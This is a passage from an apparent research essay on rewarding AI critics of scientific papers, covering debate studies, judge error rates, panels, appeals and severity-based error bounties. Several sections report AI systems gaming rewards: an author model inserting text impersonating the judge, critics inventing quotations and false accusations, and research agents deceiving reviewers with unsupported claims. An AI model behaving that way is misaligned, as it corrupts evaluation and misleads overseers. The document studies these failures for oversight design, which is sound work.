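| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | Not tested |

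The improvement among people was statistically significant, but the comparison with one-sided advice is weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, and the percentages imply only about 92 people in that group and 80 in the other. The nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Among the model judges in the table, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma finished no better than chance.

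Carro and colleagues also question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. In some tests, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to hold different prior beliefs, read a debate and then discussed it. A copy that was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that was alone in holding a wrong one. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. This is indirect evidence about debate, because it mostly shows how judges yield to a majority.

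Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made the comparison fairer by never assigning anyone a false position. One model solved a problem and defended its own answer, and a critic was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1 compared with hearing only from the solver:

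| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Abstract puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Abstract puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

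With a simpler prompt, the gain in the top row shrank to 7.3 points.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judges tended to summarise its criticism without checking it. gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking for 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but for only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to show whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more.

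In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, letting the two sides rebut each other made no measurable difference, and verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time in the successful pairs. This seems to conflict with the gain from DIAGPaper's author agent. The reason may be that Elasky and colleagues' judges could check a short problem themselves, while the judge of a long paper may need the author to point out the right appendix. A designer could start with one objection and one reply, and add rounds only if they improve the verdicts.

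The two sides may be able to cooperate instead of acting as opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested questions on which exactly one of two advisers was right. In 10 of 12 conditions, judges did better when the advisers worked together to resolve their disagreement than when they debated. Weaker judges consistently did better with cooperation, while debate worked for stronger ones.

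### What a critic learns when it is paid to win

Most of these experiments used debate only to help a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to train models. A single model based on Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to play both author and critic on competition mathematics, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress.

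When the team trained the author without a critic, its reward kept rising but its accuracy eventually fell. The author learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak for longer.

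Debate therefore produced a better author, but not a trustworthy critic. The critic's reward is 1 − r, so it gets almost nothing for admitting that a correct solution is correct, and no extra penalty for a failed objection.

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out real gaps, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely accused the author of misreading the question. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which critics exploited the judge with spurious critiques.

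In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Letting the author rebut the critic helped only with the weakened judge, and authors used the rebuttal partly to make accusations and write in capital letters.

A designer might instead reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, which requires known answers. When Kenton and colleagues tried this, the critic improved only slowly. The same model readily learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge. In preliminary trials, allowing draws worked no better than training without a critic.

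A critic's win rate is therefore a poor measure of its honesty, and a critic trained by debate still needs testing on planted errors and clean controls.

### Authors who mislead reviewers

Authors that earn reward from a reviewer's score have a similar incentive to mislead. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an open-source system in which one model does research and another, normally from a different developer, scores the work and requests changes. By default, the process ends after four rounds, or earlier if the score reaches 6 out of 10 and the author model has resolved every critical issue.

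Yang, Li and Li report that author agents use various methods to deceive the reviewer and raise their scores quickly. Users' reports and the team's debugging revealed model-generated reference answers, scores that an agent had scaled using its own predictions, and claims that the output files didn't support. The team doesn't measure how often this happens. An agent can also produce such results by mistake, so the examples don't establish that it meant to deceive.

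ARIS has the reviewer read the underlying files instead of relying on the author's summary. A new reviewer that hasn't seen the earlier conversation then compares the numbers in the paper with the raw results. A designer can apply the same rule to replies. If an author denies that test items leaked, the reply should include the search script and its output, and the adjudicator should examine both before reading the author's explanation.

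## Who decides a contested objection, and how accurately

Any judge of a contested objection, human or model, will sometimes be wrong. Suppose authors contest 100 objections, of which 20 are valid. A judge who rules correctly on 80% of each kind upholds 16 of the 20 valid objections, but also 16 of the 80 invalid ones. Half of the upheld objections are invalid, so half of the rewards go to critics who were wrong.

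When most objections are invalid, the judge's accuracy on the invalid ones matters most. If 20 of 100 objections are valid, a judge who is right about 80% of the valid objections and 95% of the invalid ones upholds 16 valid and 4 invalid objections, so 80% of the upheld objections are valid. If the two rates are swapped, the judge upholds 19 valid and 16 invalid objections, so only 54% of the upheld objections are valid. A designer should therefore measure the two rates separately.

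### How often expert graders are wrong

Most studies of human judges report how often two judges agree, which doesn't measure how accurate they are. Two judges who approve every proof always agree but miss every error.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. In four weeks they graded 5,062 proofs written by language models, mostly of school-level competition problems. Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, then:

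0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. The true rate may well be higher, because an error subtle enough to fool both judges counts as agreement.

Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a mistake. About 57% of the proofs were flawed, and if every disagreement arose this way, a single judge would pass about 9% of the flawed ones. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of a student's solution 86.7% of the time, and they too often disagreed because one of them had missed an error. In *GTBench* (2026), two experts reached only moderate agreement on proofs in graph theory.

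If Dekoninck and colleagues' judges had shared the work equally and graded every day, each would have handled about 15 proofs a day. Grading research mathematics takes much longer. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 specialists graded 39 AI-written solutions to ten unpublished research problems. Two or three of them refereed each solution, so each specialist wrote about three or four reports on average. If they wrote them all at the project's two-day meeting, they had at least half a day per report.

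The referees had good reason to go slowly, because the AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and gloss over the hardest ones, and some cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. The referees' verdicts are final in this benchmark, so it can't measure how often the referees were wrong.

Known bugs provide an independent way to check reviewers' judgments. When 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities, none found all the confirmed ones. In an online experiment with 150 participants, asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability, and adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement.

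These reviewers had to find the bugs themselves. An adjudicator is told where the alleged flaw is and what it is, which should make a real flaw much easier to see. But the adjudicator may still rule incorrectly. Critiques made no significant difference when OpenAI's contractors had 20 minutes to judge hard competition programs. There is little direct evidence on how accurately people rule on stated objections, so the error rates above are only a rough guide.

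### How FrontierMath's errors came to light

Mistakes in expert-written questions can survive expert review. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and other experts reviewed each one for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI commissioned second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

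That figure was either far too low or based on a narrower definition of error. The site systems-analysis.ru, a secondary source, describes a second review of 35 problems that found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. Two in 35 is close to 1 in 20, so Epoch may have counted only the wrong answers.

In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid, but promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores. The corrected version followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the changes were:

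| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

AI tools helped find the errors, and Epoch assigned people to confirm them. Epoch doesn't report how many flags its reviewers rejected, so we can't calculate the precision of the AI-assisted review. The 42% may also include wording faults that left the answer unchanged.

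A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who spends less time may only be checking whether the solution looks plausible. In Humanity's Last Exam, another expert-written set, specialists using AI research tools found that peer-reviewed evidence directly conflicted with about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions.

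An adjudicator shouldn't reject a specific objection just because earlier reviewers approved the paper, since those reviewers may never have checked the point the critic disputes.

### Using a second model as the judge

Models are cheap judges, and on competition proofs they are now nearly as reliable as people. In a study by Dekoninck and colleagues, GPT-5's verdicts matched the human labels for 89.3% of 292 test proofs, almost as often as two people agreed with each other. Judging all 292 proofs cost $118, or about 40 cents each.

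Taking the majority vote of five GPT-5 runs raised the figure only to 90.8%. If the runs' mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 99% of the time. Some of the shortfall comes from errors in the human labels, but most of it must come from mistakes that the runs share.

Models are also poor judges of their own work. Of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested, three were least accurate when judging their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 judged only 76.9% of its own proofs correctly. This is a reason not to let an author agent rule on objections to its work, even though it may be able to explain that work.

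Models seem to have particular trouble deciding how serious an error is. The model in the teaching-assistant study often identified a real mistake but deducted more for it than the human graders did. The model judges in *QEDBENCH* (2026) sometimes noticed a fatal flaw in a university-level proof but still gave generous partial credit. A designer can use a model to check whether an alleged error exists and have a person judge how serious it is.

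Polished writing can mislead models too. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a model grader with neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points on a seven-point scale. Most of the largest disagreements involved well-presented proofs with basic logical errors. But Dekoninck and colleagues found that reference solutions made little difference to the verdicts of the models they tested, so a reference may matter more for awarding marks than for a simple verdict.

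*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with experts on 840 solutions. The grader's scores correlated well with the experts' overall, but it sometimes missed high-level logical errors or penalised correct solutions that used an unusual approach. Its developers recommend using it alongside human graders.

### The objection check in the conjecture study

*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) includes a model-based adjudicator in its evaluation. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed new mathematical conjectures, and each went to a referee agent with a budget of $3.50 and 60 steps. The referee labels each objection blocking, major or minor, and lists the evidence or revision that would settle it.

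A second agent, from a different model family, checks every blocking or major objection. It has up to $2 and 40 steps, and can search the literature and run computations. Its instructions tell it to open any source the objection cites, verify any counterexample and check each step of any argument. It then chooses one of four outcomes:

- **Standing:** the objection is correct and as serious as the referee said.
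- **Downgraded:** it is correct but less serious.
- **Resolved:** it is mistaken, and the checker must say exactly why.
- **Cannot assess:** the checker couldn't verify it, and must say what is missing.

A conjecture fails if a blocking objection survives and needs revision if only a major one does. Otherwise it passes.

The "downgraded" outcome is worth copying because it lets a judge accept a nitpick as true without treating it as a serious flaw. But Kambhamettu and colleagues don't report how often objections stood, or compare the checker's rulings with an expert's. A mathematician judged which conjecture was better in each of 12 pairs and agreed with the model judges' majority on 9, but that doesn't measure how accurate the objection checks were.

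The rule also requires the checker and the critic to come from different model families, but it allows the checker to share a family with the author. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked the objections that Grok 4.7 raised against another Claude model's conjectures. A checker from a third family would be better, if one is available and good enough.

Another risk is losing objections that the checker couldn't assess, which would apparently be dropped just like those it had refuted. The models that compared conjectures saw only the objections that the checker had upheld, and were told to treat them as established facts. If it had upheld none, the models were told that no serious objection had survived.

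### Panels and appeals

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right with probability:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Of the 100 contested objections, the panel upholds about 18 of the 20 valid ones and 8 of the 80 invalid ones. The share of upheld objections that are valid rises from 50% to about 68%.

Judges with the same training, or models from the same family, are likely to share some mistakes. Suppose that in some cases all three judges reach the same verdict, which is right 80% of the time, and that in the rest they err independently:

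| Cases in which the judges err or succeed together | Majority is right | Upheld objections that are valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 68% |
| A quarter | 87.2% | 63% |
| Half | 84.8% | 58% |
| All | 80.0% | 50% |

If half the cases are like this, the panel loses half its gain in accuracy. Adding more judges of the same kind then helps less than adding one who makes different mistakes.

A three-judge panel can reach the same verdicts with fewer rulings if the designer asks two judges first and brings in the third only when they disagree. With independent judges, this takes an average of 2.32 rulings per case. If the designer instead upholds an objection only when both of the first two judges accept it, 80% of upheld objections are valid, but the judges reject 36% of the valid ones.

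Appeals can make the results worse if only one side may use them. Suppose critics appeal every rejection to a second judge who is also right 80% of the time and has the final word. The second judge upholds about three more valid objections and 13 more invalid ones, so the valid share of upheld objections falls from 50% to 40%. If only authors may appeal, they get many invalid objections overturned, but also some valid ones. If both sides always appeal, the second judge decides every case, so the results are no more accurate than if that judge had decided at the start. An appeal helps if the second judge is better, has more time or sees new evidence.

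The main candidates compare as follows:

| Who decides | Cost | Conflict of interest | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | Low, since the author knows the work | Strong | Rejecting valid objections |
| One expert | Minutes for a competition proof, half a day or more for research | Small if the expert is independent and blinded | About 5% on competition proofs if errors are independent, unknown on research |
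| A panel of three | 2.3 to 3 times as much | As for one expert, but one biased judge can't decide alone | Lower, if the judges make different mistakes |
| A second model | Cents to a few dollars | Possible if it shares a family with the author or critic | About 10% disagreement with human labels on competition proofs, and unreliable on seriousness |
| A chain of appeal | An extra ruling for each appeal | Favours whichever side may appeal | That of the last judge |

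### From the author's reply to a ruling

The author should answer the objection first, because this takes little effort and may end the dispute. If the author concedes an error, the critic can be rewarded without a judge. The exception is when one operator runs both the author and the critic, since that operator could insert easy errors and then concede them to collect the reward.

If a machine can settle the point, the next step should be to run the critic's script or check a formal proof by machine. A person still has to check the formal statement. Epoch AI announced a set of 68 open problems for AI systems in which AI wrote 18 of the formal statements, and Epoch warns that errors may remain.

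For the remaining disputes, the designer can ask two judges to rule separately. If the question is whether an alleged fact is true, such as whether a cited paper contains a certain theorem, one judge can be a model from another family. A person should decide whether the fact matters, for example whether a 1.9-point lead on the clean test items still supports the paper's claim. If the two judges disagree, a specialist with more time decides.

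The judges shouldn't know which person or system wrote the paper or the objection, or what the other judge decided. The First Proof organisers gave each solution a random animal name, and only the editors knew which system had written it. This was sensible, since the project had accepted donations from OpenAI, whose model was one of the four tested. But some referees asked these editors for help when they were unsure where one grade ended and the next began. In a critic scheme, whoever answers such questions should be blinded as well.

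Blinded judges can still be given useful information. Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges a list of possible problems written by the model o4-mini, without its verdict. The judges said the list helped them find errors, and they didn't agree with o4-mini's verdicts significantly more often than before.

Each ruling should state whether the alleged fact is true, whether it damages the claim, what the judge checked and how long the check took. The judge should name the passage or output that decided it, so that someone else can check the ruling quickly. Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications, which hosted the First Proof grading, promised in *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) that the results would include referee reports and editorial reasoning.

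The designer should also test the judges the way a meta-verifier is tested, by mixing in objections whose validity is known, without telling the judges which ones. If a judge rules correctly on 40 of 50 such objections, the estimated accuracy is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. Distinguishing a good judge from a mediocre one therefore takes many test cases, and it takes even more to measure separately how often a judge accepts invalid objections and how often they reject valid ones.

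Either side should be able to reopen a case by producing new evidence or pointing to a specific mistake in the ruling. Repeating the original argument shouldn't be enough, because otherwise whoever has more time and computing power will keep appealing. The designer should also send a random sample of settled cases, including rejected objections, to a fresh judge, because a convenient mistake may leave no one with an incentive to question it. If a ruling changes, the critic's reward or penalty and the public record of the claim should change too. Judges' mistakes matter even more when critics must post a bond, since a critic that is right can still lose it.

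### When the judge cannot decide

Judges cannot always settle a dispute in the time available. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some AI solutions in the first round of First Proof were nearly impossible to vet for correctness. Dekoninck and colleagues let judges abstain when a proof was too complex or outside their expertise, or mark a ruling as uncertain. Without such an option, judges have to guess, and readers of the rulings cannot tell which ones were guesses.

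If an undecided objection counts as rejected, critics will avoid difficult subjects. Suppose the reward b and the penalty c are both 1, so that a critic gains from filing when it is more than 50% confident. If the judge can't decide 40% of objections, valid and invalid alike, and the critic is penalized for those too, the threshold rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. If undecided objections earned the full reward, critics would have an incentive to write objections that nobody could resolve.

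Paying nothing and charging nothing avoids both problems. If u is the chance that the judge can't decide, an objection with probability p of being valid earns on average:

(1 − u) × [pb − (1 − p)c]

The factor (1 − u) shrinks the expected reward without changing its sign, so the threshold stays at 50%. A critic still has less to gain from a difficult objection than from an easy one, and an undecided case still uses the judge's time. If critics file too many objections that end undecided, the designer can deduct a small penalty for each, as for a withdrawn objection. The record should list the objection as undecided and state what evidence is missing. If someone later supplies that evidence and the objection proves valid, the critic should receive its full reward.

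## Judging whether an error changes a study's conclusion

A judge who rules that test items leaked has settled only whether the alleged fact is true. To decide how much the objection is worth, it helps to ask three questions separately:

1. Is there an error?
2. Does correcting it change a number that the paper reports?
3. Does the stated conclusion still follow?

A wrong axis label doesn't change any of a study's numbers, and a miscounted sample changes a number but usually not the conclusion. A conclusion can also be unsupported even when all the numbers are correct, as when a paper credits model A's lead over model B to its training method without comparing models of the same size.

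### Fixing the test before the rerun

The judge, or the critic under the judge's eye, can answer the last two questions in five steps:

1. Copy the conclusion word for word, and split it if it makes more than one assertion.
2. Write down what result would still support each assertion, including the statistical test and the threshold. Use the paper's own test unless that test is the alleged error.
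3. Correct the error and leave everything else alone.
4. Rerun the analysis and apply the test.
5. List the later claims that use the result, and check each of them too.

The first two steps come before the rerun because both sides could gain from making those choices after seeing the result. An author whose lead has shrunk can say that the paper meant only that A was competitive, and a critic can try thresholds until the lead falls short of one. The third step is needed because a critic who fixes the error and also drops some outliers can't show which change altered the result.

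A conclusion may need to be split into separate claims, because an error can change one without changing another. The abstract of a 2018 paper on police killings in the United States linked disproportionate use of lethal force against Black people to both the implicit prejudices and the stereotypes of White residents, beyond demographic factors. *Error report for Hehman et al. (2018)* found that the paper's outcome variable didn't properly adjust for the Black share of the population. In a model that adjusted for it better, the relationship with prejudice was no longer significant, but the relationship with a stereotype linking Black people with weapons remained.

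### Recomputing the lead without the leaked items

Suppose that A answered all 400 leaked items correctly and the baseline answered 270 of them, slightly fewer than in the earlier script's output. The judge fixes the conclusion as "A beats the baseline" and requires a lead of at least 1.96 standard errors, the usual 5% threshold. If A scores a and the baseline scores b on n items, and the judge treats the scores as independent samples, the standard error of the lead is:

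SE = √(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n)

Without the leaked items, A has 6,700 right out of 9,600 and the baseline has 6,530. Now suppose instead that 800 items leaked, and that A answered all of them correctly and the baseline 540:

| Items counted | A | Baseline | A's lead | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 71.0% | 68.0% | 3.0 points | 4.6 |
| Without 400 leaked items | 69.8% | 68.0% | 1.8 points | 2.65 |
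| Without 800 leaked items | 68.5% | 68.0% | 0.4 points | 0.6 |

With 400 leaked items, A's lead shrinks by about 40% but the conclusion still holds. With 800, the paper's results no longer support the claim that A is better. The judge should then rule the claim "unsupported" rather than "false", because the 95% range for the lead runs from about −0.9 to 1.8 points and A may still be better.

The wording of the claim also matters. If the abstract had claimed a lead of at least two points, even the smaller leak would have left that claim unsupported.

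The choice of test can matter as much. Both models answered the same items, so their scores aren't independent. A paired test uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. It usually makes a given lead more significant, because models tend to fail on the same hard items. After the larger leak, A leads by 40 items out of 9,200. That lead would be significant in a paired test if the models differed on fewer than about 417 items, which is possible for two versions of the same model. Someone who chose the test after seeing the results could therefore choose whether the lead counts as significant.

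The baseline got 67.5% of the leaked items right and 68.0% of the others, which suggests that the two sets are about equally hard. Deleting the leaked items to correct the error therefore probably wouldn't make the test much harder or easier.

### Tracing the claims that depend on a result

An error's location is of little use in judging how serious it is. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lists 18 corrections to a political-science article by Coppock and colleagues, with the corrected values taken from a full rerun of the analysis. Eight are to the reference list. Only one changes a conclusion, and the error it fixes came from a copying mistake in the code for an appendix table.

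The article claimed that the effects of fact-checks were still detectable more than two weeks later. The only statistical support for that claim was a table whose models used the wrong survey wave. After the correction, an estimated 34% of the original effect remained, but the 95% range ran from −7% to 76%. Because that range included zero, the results no longer supported the claim, though they still supported the claim that effects last a week. A judge who looked only at the table might well have dismissed the mistake as a minor error in the appendix.

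Another correction changes the numbers substantially but not the main conclusion. A filter in the code had no effect, so the analysis included people who had never seen the claims. The article had reported that fact-checks and misinformation moved people's attitudes by less than a quarter of a point, but the corrected figures are 0.80 and 0.74. Facts still move beliefs much more than attitudes, but by a factor of about 13 instead of 55. Because this error made the effects look smaller than they were, judges shouldn't assume that every mistake makes a study's results look stronger.

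Claims in other papers may also depend on the number. *Error Report #3* re-examines a 2015 meta-analysis of the IRAP, a psychological test, and finds 308 more effect sizes that met the original inclusion criteria. Adding them lowers the average correlation from 0.45 to 0.22, with a 95% range of 0.15 to 0.29. The new figure still supports the claim that a positive correlation exists. But a later study needs about 37 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.45, and about 160 for one of 0.22. Anyone who planned a study using 0.45 probably recruited far too few people.

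### How the ERROR programme grades and pays

ERROR, which the psychologists Malte Elson, Ian Hussey and Ruben Arslan launched in February 2024, may be the longest-running attempt to pay people for finding errors in research according to how severe the errors are. It pays experts to check influential psychology papers, with the authors' consent. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* (2024) explains that a reviewer writes a report, a supervisor evaluates it, the authors reply, and ERROR publishes a summary with a recommendation. University of Bern's *ERROR* states that the programme itself decides how severe the reviewer's findings are, so neither the reviewer nor the author does.

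Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that reviewers receive up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus for errors that rises with severity, up to 2,500 francs. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a review that finds nothing earns at least $285, and a recommended retraction earns an extra $2,835. Authors get 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

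The published decisions distinguish "Minor Errors", which don't affect the core conclusions, from a "Major Error", which affects at least one. Four cases show how ERROR applies this:

| Paper | Errors found | Effect on the conclusions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wessel (2018) | A coding mistake in a figure, overlooked papers, miscopied values | None | Minor |
| Joel et al. (2017) | 38 predictors reported instead of 40, undocumented handling of missing data, optimistic estimates | None, because an independent sample supported them | Minor |
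| Cikara et al. (2014) | Rounding, effect-size calculations, a typo | None, and the main results reproduced once the code was repaired | Minor |
| Hehman et al. (2018) | An outcome that didn't properly adjust for population | One part failed and another survived | Major, correction recommended |

The second case is the most useful for a designer. *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* acknowledges that readers might have drawn different conclusions if they had seen only the optimistic estimates. The same flaw could therefore be major in a paper without an independent sample. Even after a minor grade, ERROR publishes the report and asks authors to mention the errors in future. *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)* also credits the reviewer and the author with producing working, public code for a paper that nobody could reproduce a year earlier.

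By July 2025, the programme had completed four reviews and found one major error, as Elson reports in *The ERROR project*. We can't estimate how common major errors are from these reviews, because by August 2024 only 17 authors of 134 selected papers had agreed to a review, and authors who expect a review to find errors are probably less likely to agree.

Arslan's own *Bug Bounty Program*, which covers mistakes in his work, follows the three questions more closely. A coding error that changes a number in the manuscript but no conclusion earns €50. One that changes a conclusion earns €200, and one that changes the main conclusion in the abstract earns €400. A better statistical model that leads to a different conclusion earns €100. Arslan says the amounts also reflect how objectively a claim can be settled, because he wants to avoid long arguments over payment.

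### How far to trust a severity grade

There is little direct evidence on whether two graders would give an error the same severity. ERROR's reports don't show this, because each contains a single decision. But in Wessel's case, a journal editor independently reached a similar view. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that Wessel contacted the editor, who decided no correction was necessary.

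The closest new evidence on models comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which reports that every model tested rated the strength of evidence in papers on microbes and cancer much as the experts did. GPT-5 was slightly stricter, and two Gemini 2.5 models were slightly more lenient. But rating the evidence in a whole paper is different from judging how one error affects it. The models also tended to list the same limitations as each other, while the experts listed different ones, so three models agreeing on a grade may provide less evidence than three experts agreeing.

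Models can also treat almost anything as a serious error. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports a test in which three open models were asked whether articles in eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B flagged almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B flagged over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. The answers depended much more on the model than on the journal. An informal check found that some of the allegations were wrong, some were plausible, and some identified real but trivial errors, such as a missing decimal point.

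A designer can test severity graders with planted errors, as long as the answer key records how each error affects the conclusion. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) plants several useful kinds, including a speed-up changed from 2.25 to 2.5 times and a claim strengthened from "performs comparably" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". The designer could add pairs like the two leaks, of 400 and 800 items. A grader who rates both leaks equally severe is judging the type of error and ignoring its effect.

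### Errors that nobody can rerun

Sometimes the data no longer exists or the authors can't legally share it, as ERROR's team has found. The critic may still be able to work out how large the error would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose A's training data is private, so nobody can count the leaked items. If A answers every leaked item correctly and the baseline answers 67.5% of them correctly, A's lead falls below 1.96 standard errors at about 540 leaked items and disappears at about 920. The judge then only has to decide whether a leak of that size is plausible, which it is if A can complete 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen test items word for word.

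Such a calculation won't work for a historian's untested premise, but the judge can still trace the argument and ask whether other evidence in the paper supports the conclusion, as the independent sample did for Joel and colleagues. If the third question is still unanswered, the designer can reward the critic for the confirmed error now and give the rest of the reward if someone later shows that the conclusion fails.

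### Small errors that matter together

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper on government debt. A student trying to reproduce it found that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 intended countries. Elson told Nature that this error and two others together left the conclusions weaker than they had first appeared. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the errors but maintained that their overall conclusion was sound. Agreeing in advance on how to test whether a conclusion survives correction could at least have narrowed that dispute.

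Grading errors one at a time can miss their joint effect. Suppose the invented paper has no leak but has three marking errors, each of which credits A with 80 items it got wrong:

| Errors corrected | A's lead in items | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 4.6 |
| Any one | 220 | 3.4 |
| Any two | 140 | 2.1 |
| All three | 60 | 0.9 |

Suppose three critics each find an error in a study, and the conclusion changes only when all three errors are corrected. If the judge tests each error separately, all three critics get the lower grade for errors that don't change the conclusion. If the judge instead corrects the errors in the order they were filed, the third critic gets the whole reward for overturning the conclusion. It's fairer to rerun the analysis with every confirmed error corrected and split the reward equally. When the errors differ in size, the designer can average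 each one's contribution over every possible order of correction, a rule that economists call the Shapley value. The rerun should include errors that biased the result against the study's conclusion, since correcting only those that favored it could overturn a sound conclusion.

### Critics who exaggerate severity

If more severe errors earn larger rewards, critics have an incentive to call every error fatal. The designer should base the reward on the judge's grade instead of the critic's label, but a false label may still influence the judge and will waste time. One remedy is to require the critic to submit the corrected number and state which sentence in the paper no longer holds.

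A deduction for overstated severity also helps. Suppose that an error which changes only a number earns 50, and one that overturns a conclusion earns 200 if the critic claimed that it would. If the judge downgrades the claim, the critic gets 50 minus a deduction d. A critic who believes that the conclusion fails with probability s gains from claiming so when:

s > d / (150 + d)

With a deduction of d = 50, the threshold is 25%, and a critic that finds a real error but overstates it earns nothing. Raising the threshold to 50% would require d = 150. The same critic would then lose 100 for a true objection, so it might not report the error at all. The smaller deduction is probably better, because the judge will check the severity anyway.

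### Paying by consequence or for any true error

The case for rewarding every true error equally is that it's simpler. The judge never has to answer the third question, which is often the hardest, and critics have no reason to exaggerate an error's importance. It also rewards the work of checking regardless of luck, since a critic can't know in advance whether a mistake in the code will overturn a conclusion or be harmless because the study had a second sample.

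Trivial errors are much easier to find than serious ones and may never run out. After his ERROR review, Wessel estimated a 96% chance that at least one mistake remained in his data. At a flat €50 per error, the eight reference-list errors in Coppock and colleagues' article would earn €400, while the coding mistake whose correction removed one of its conclusions would earn €50. Under Arslan's prices, the coding mistake would earn at least €200 and a typo would earn a beer. Software auditing contests also give more points for severe findings.

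If critics were rewarded only for overturning a study's conclusion, they would avoid carefully tested papers, and none would report the first of three errors that change the conclusion only in combination. They would also be rewarded for finding a defensible analysis that overturns the result, whether or not the original contained a mistake.

It seems best to pay nothing for a true remark that affects neither a reported number nor a claim, a modest sum for an error that changes a reported number, and several times as much for an error that means a stated conclusion no longer follows. The ratio between the two payments affects which errors critics look for. At Arslan's rates of €400 for an error in a main conclusion and €50 for a wrong number, checking conclusions pays better only if finding one such error takes less time than finding eight wrong numbers. If critics mostly report wrong numbers,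 the designer can raise the ratio.

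## Rewarding critics when no one can check them

Sometimes nobody can tell whether an objection is right, at least not in time to reward the critic for it. A designer with thousands of AI-written papers, for example, may have enough expert time to check only a few dozen.

Economists have a method called peer prediction for cases where no one can check the critics' reports. Two critics report on the same claim without seeing each other's reports, and the designer rewards each one according to how its report relates to the other's. The designer hopes that two critics who read a paper carefully will tend to flag the same claims, because the flaws are real.

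Suppose 20% of a large set of claims are flawed. A careful critic flags 80% of the flawed claims and 10% of the sound ones, so it flags 24% of all claims. Suppose also that any two critics make their mistakes independently.

### Why the designer shouldn't just reward agreement

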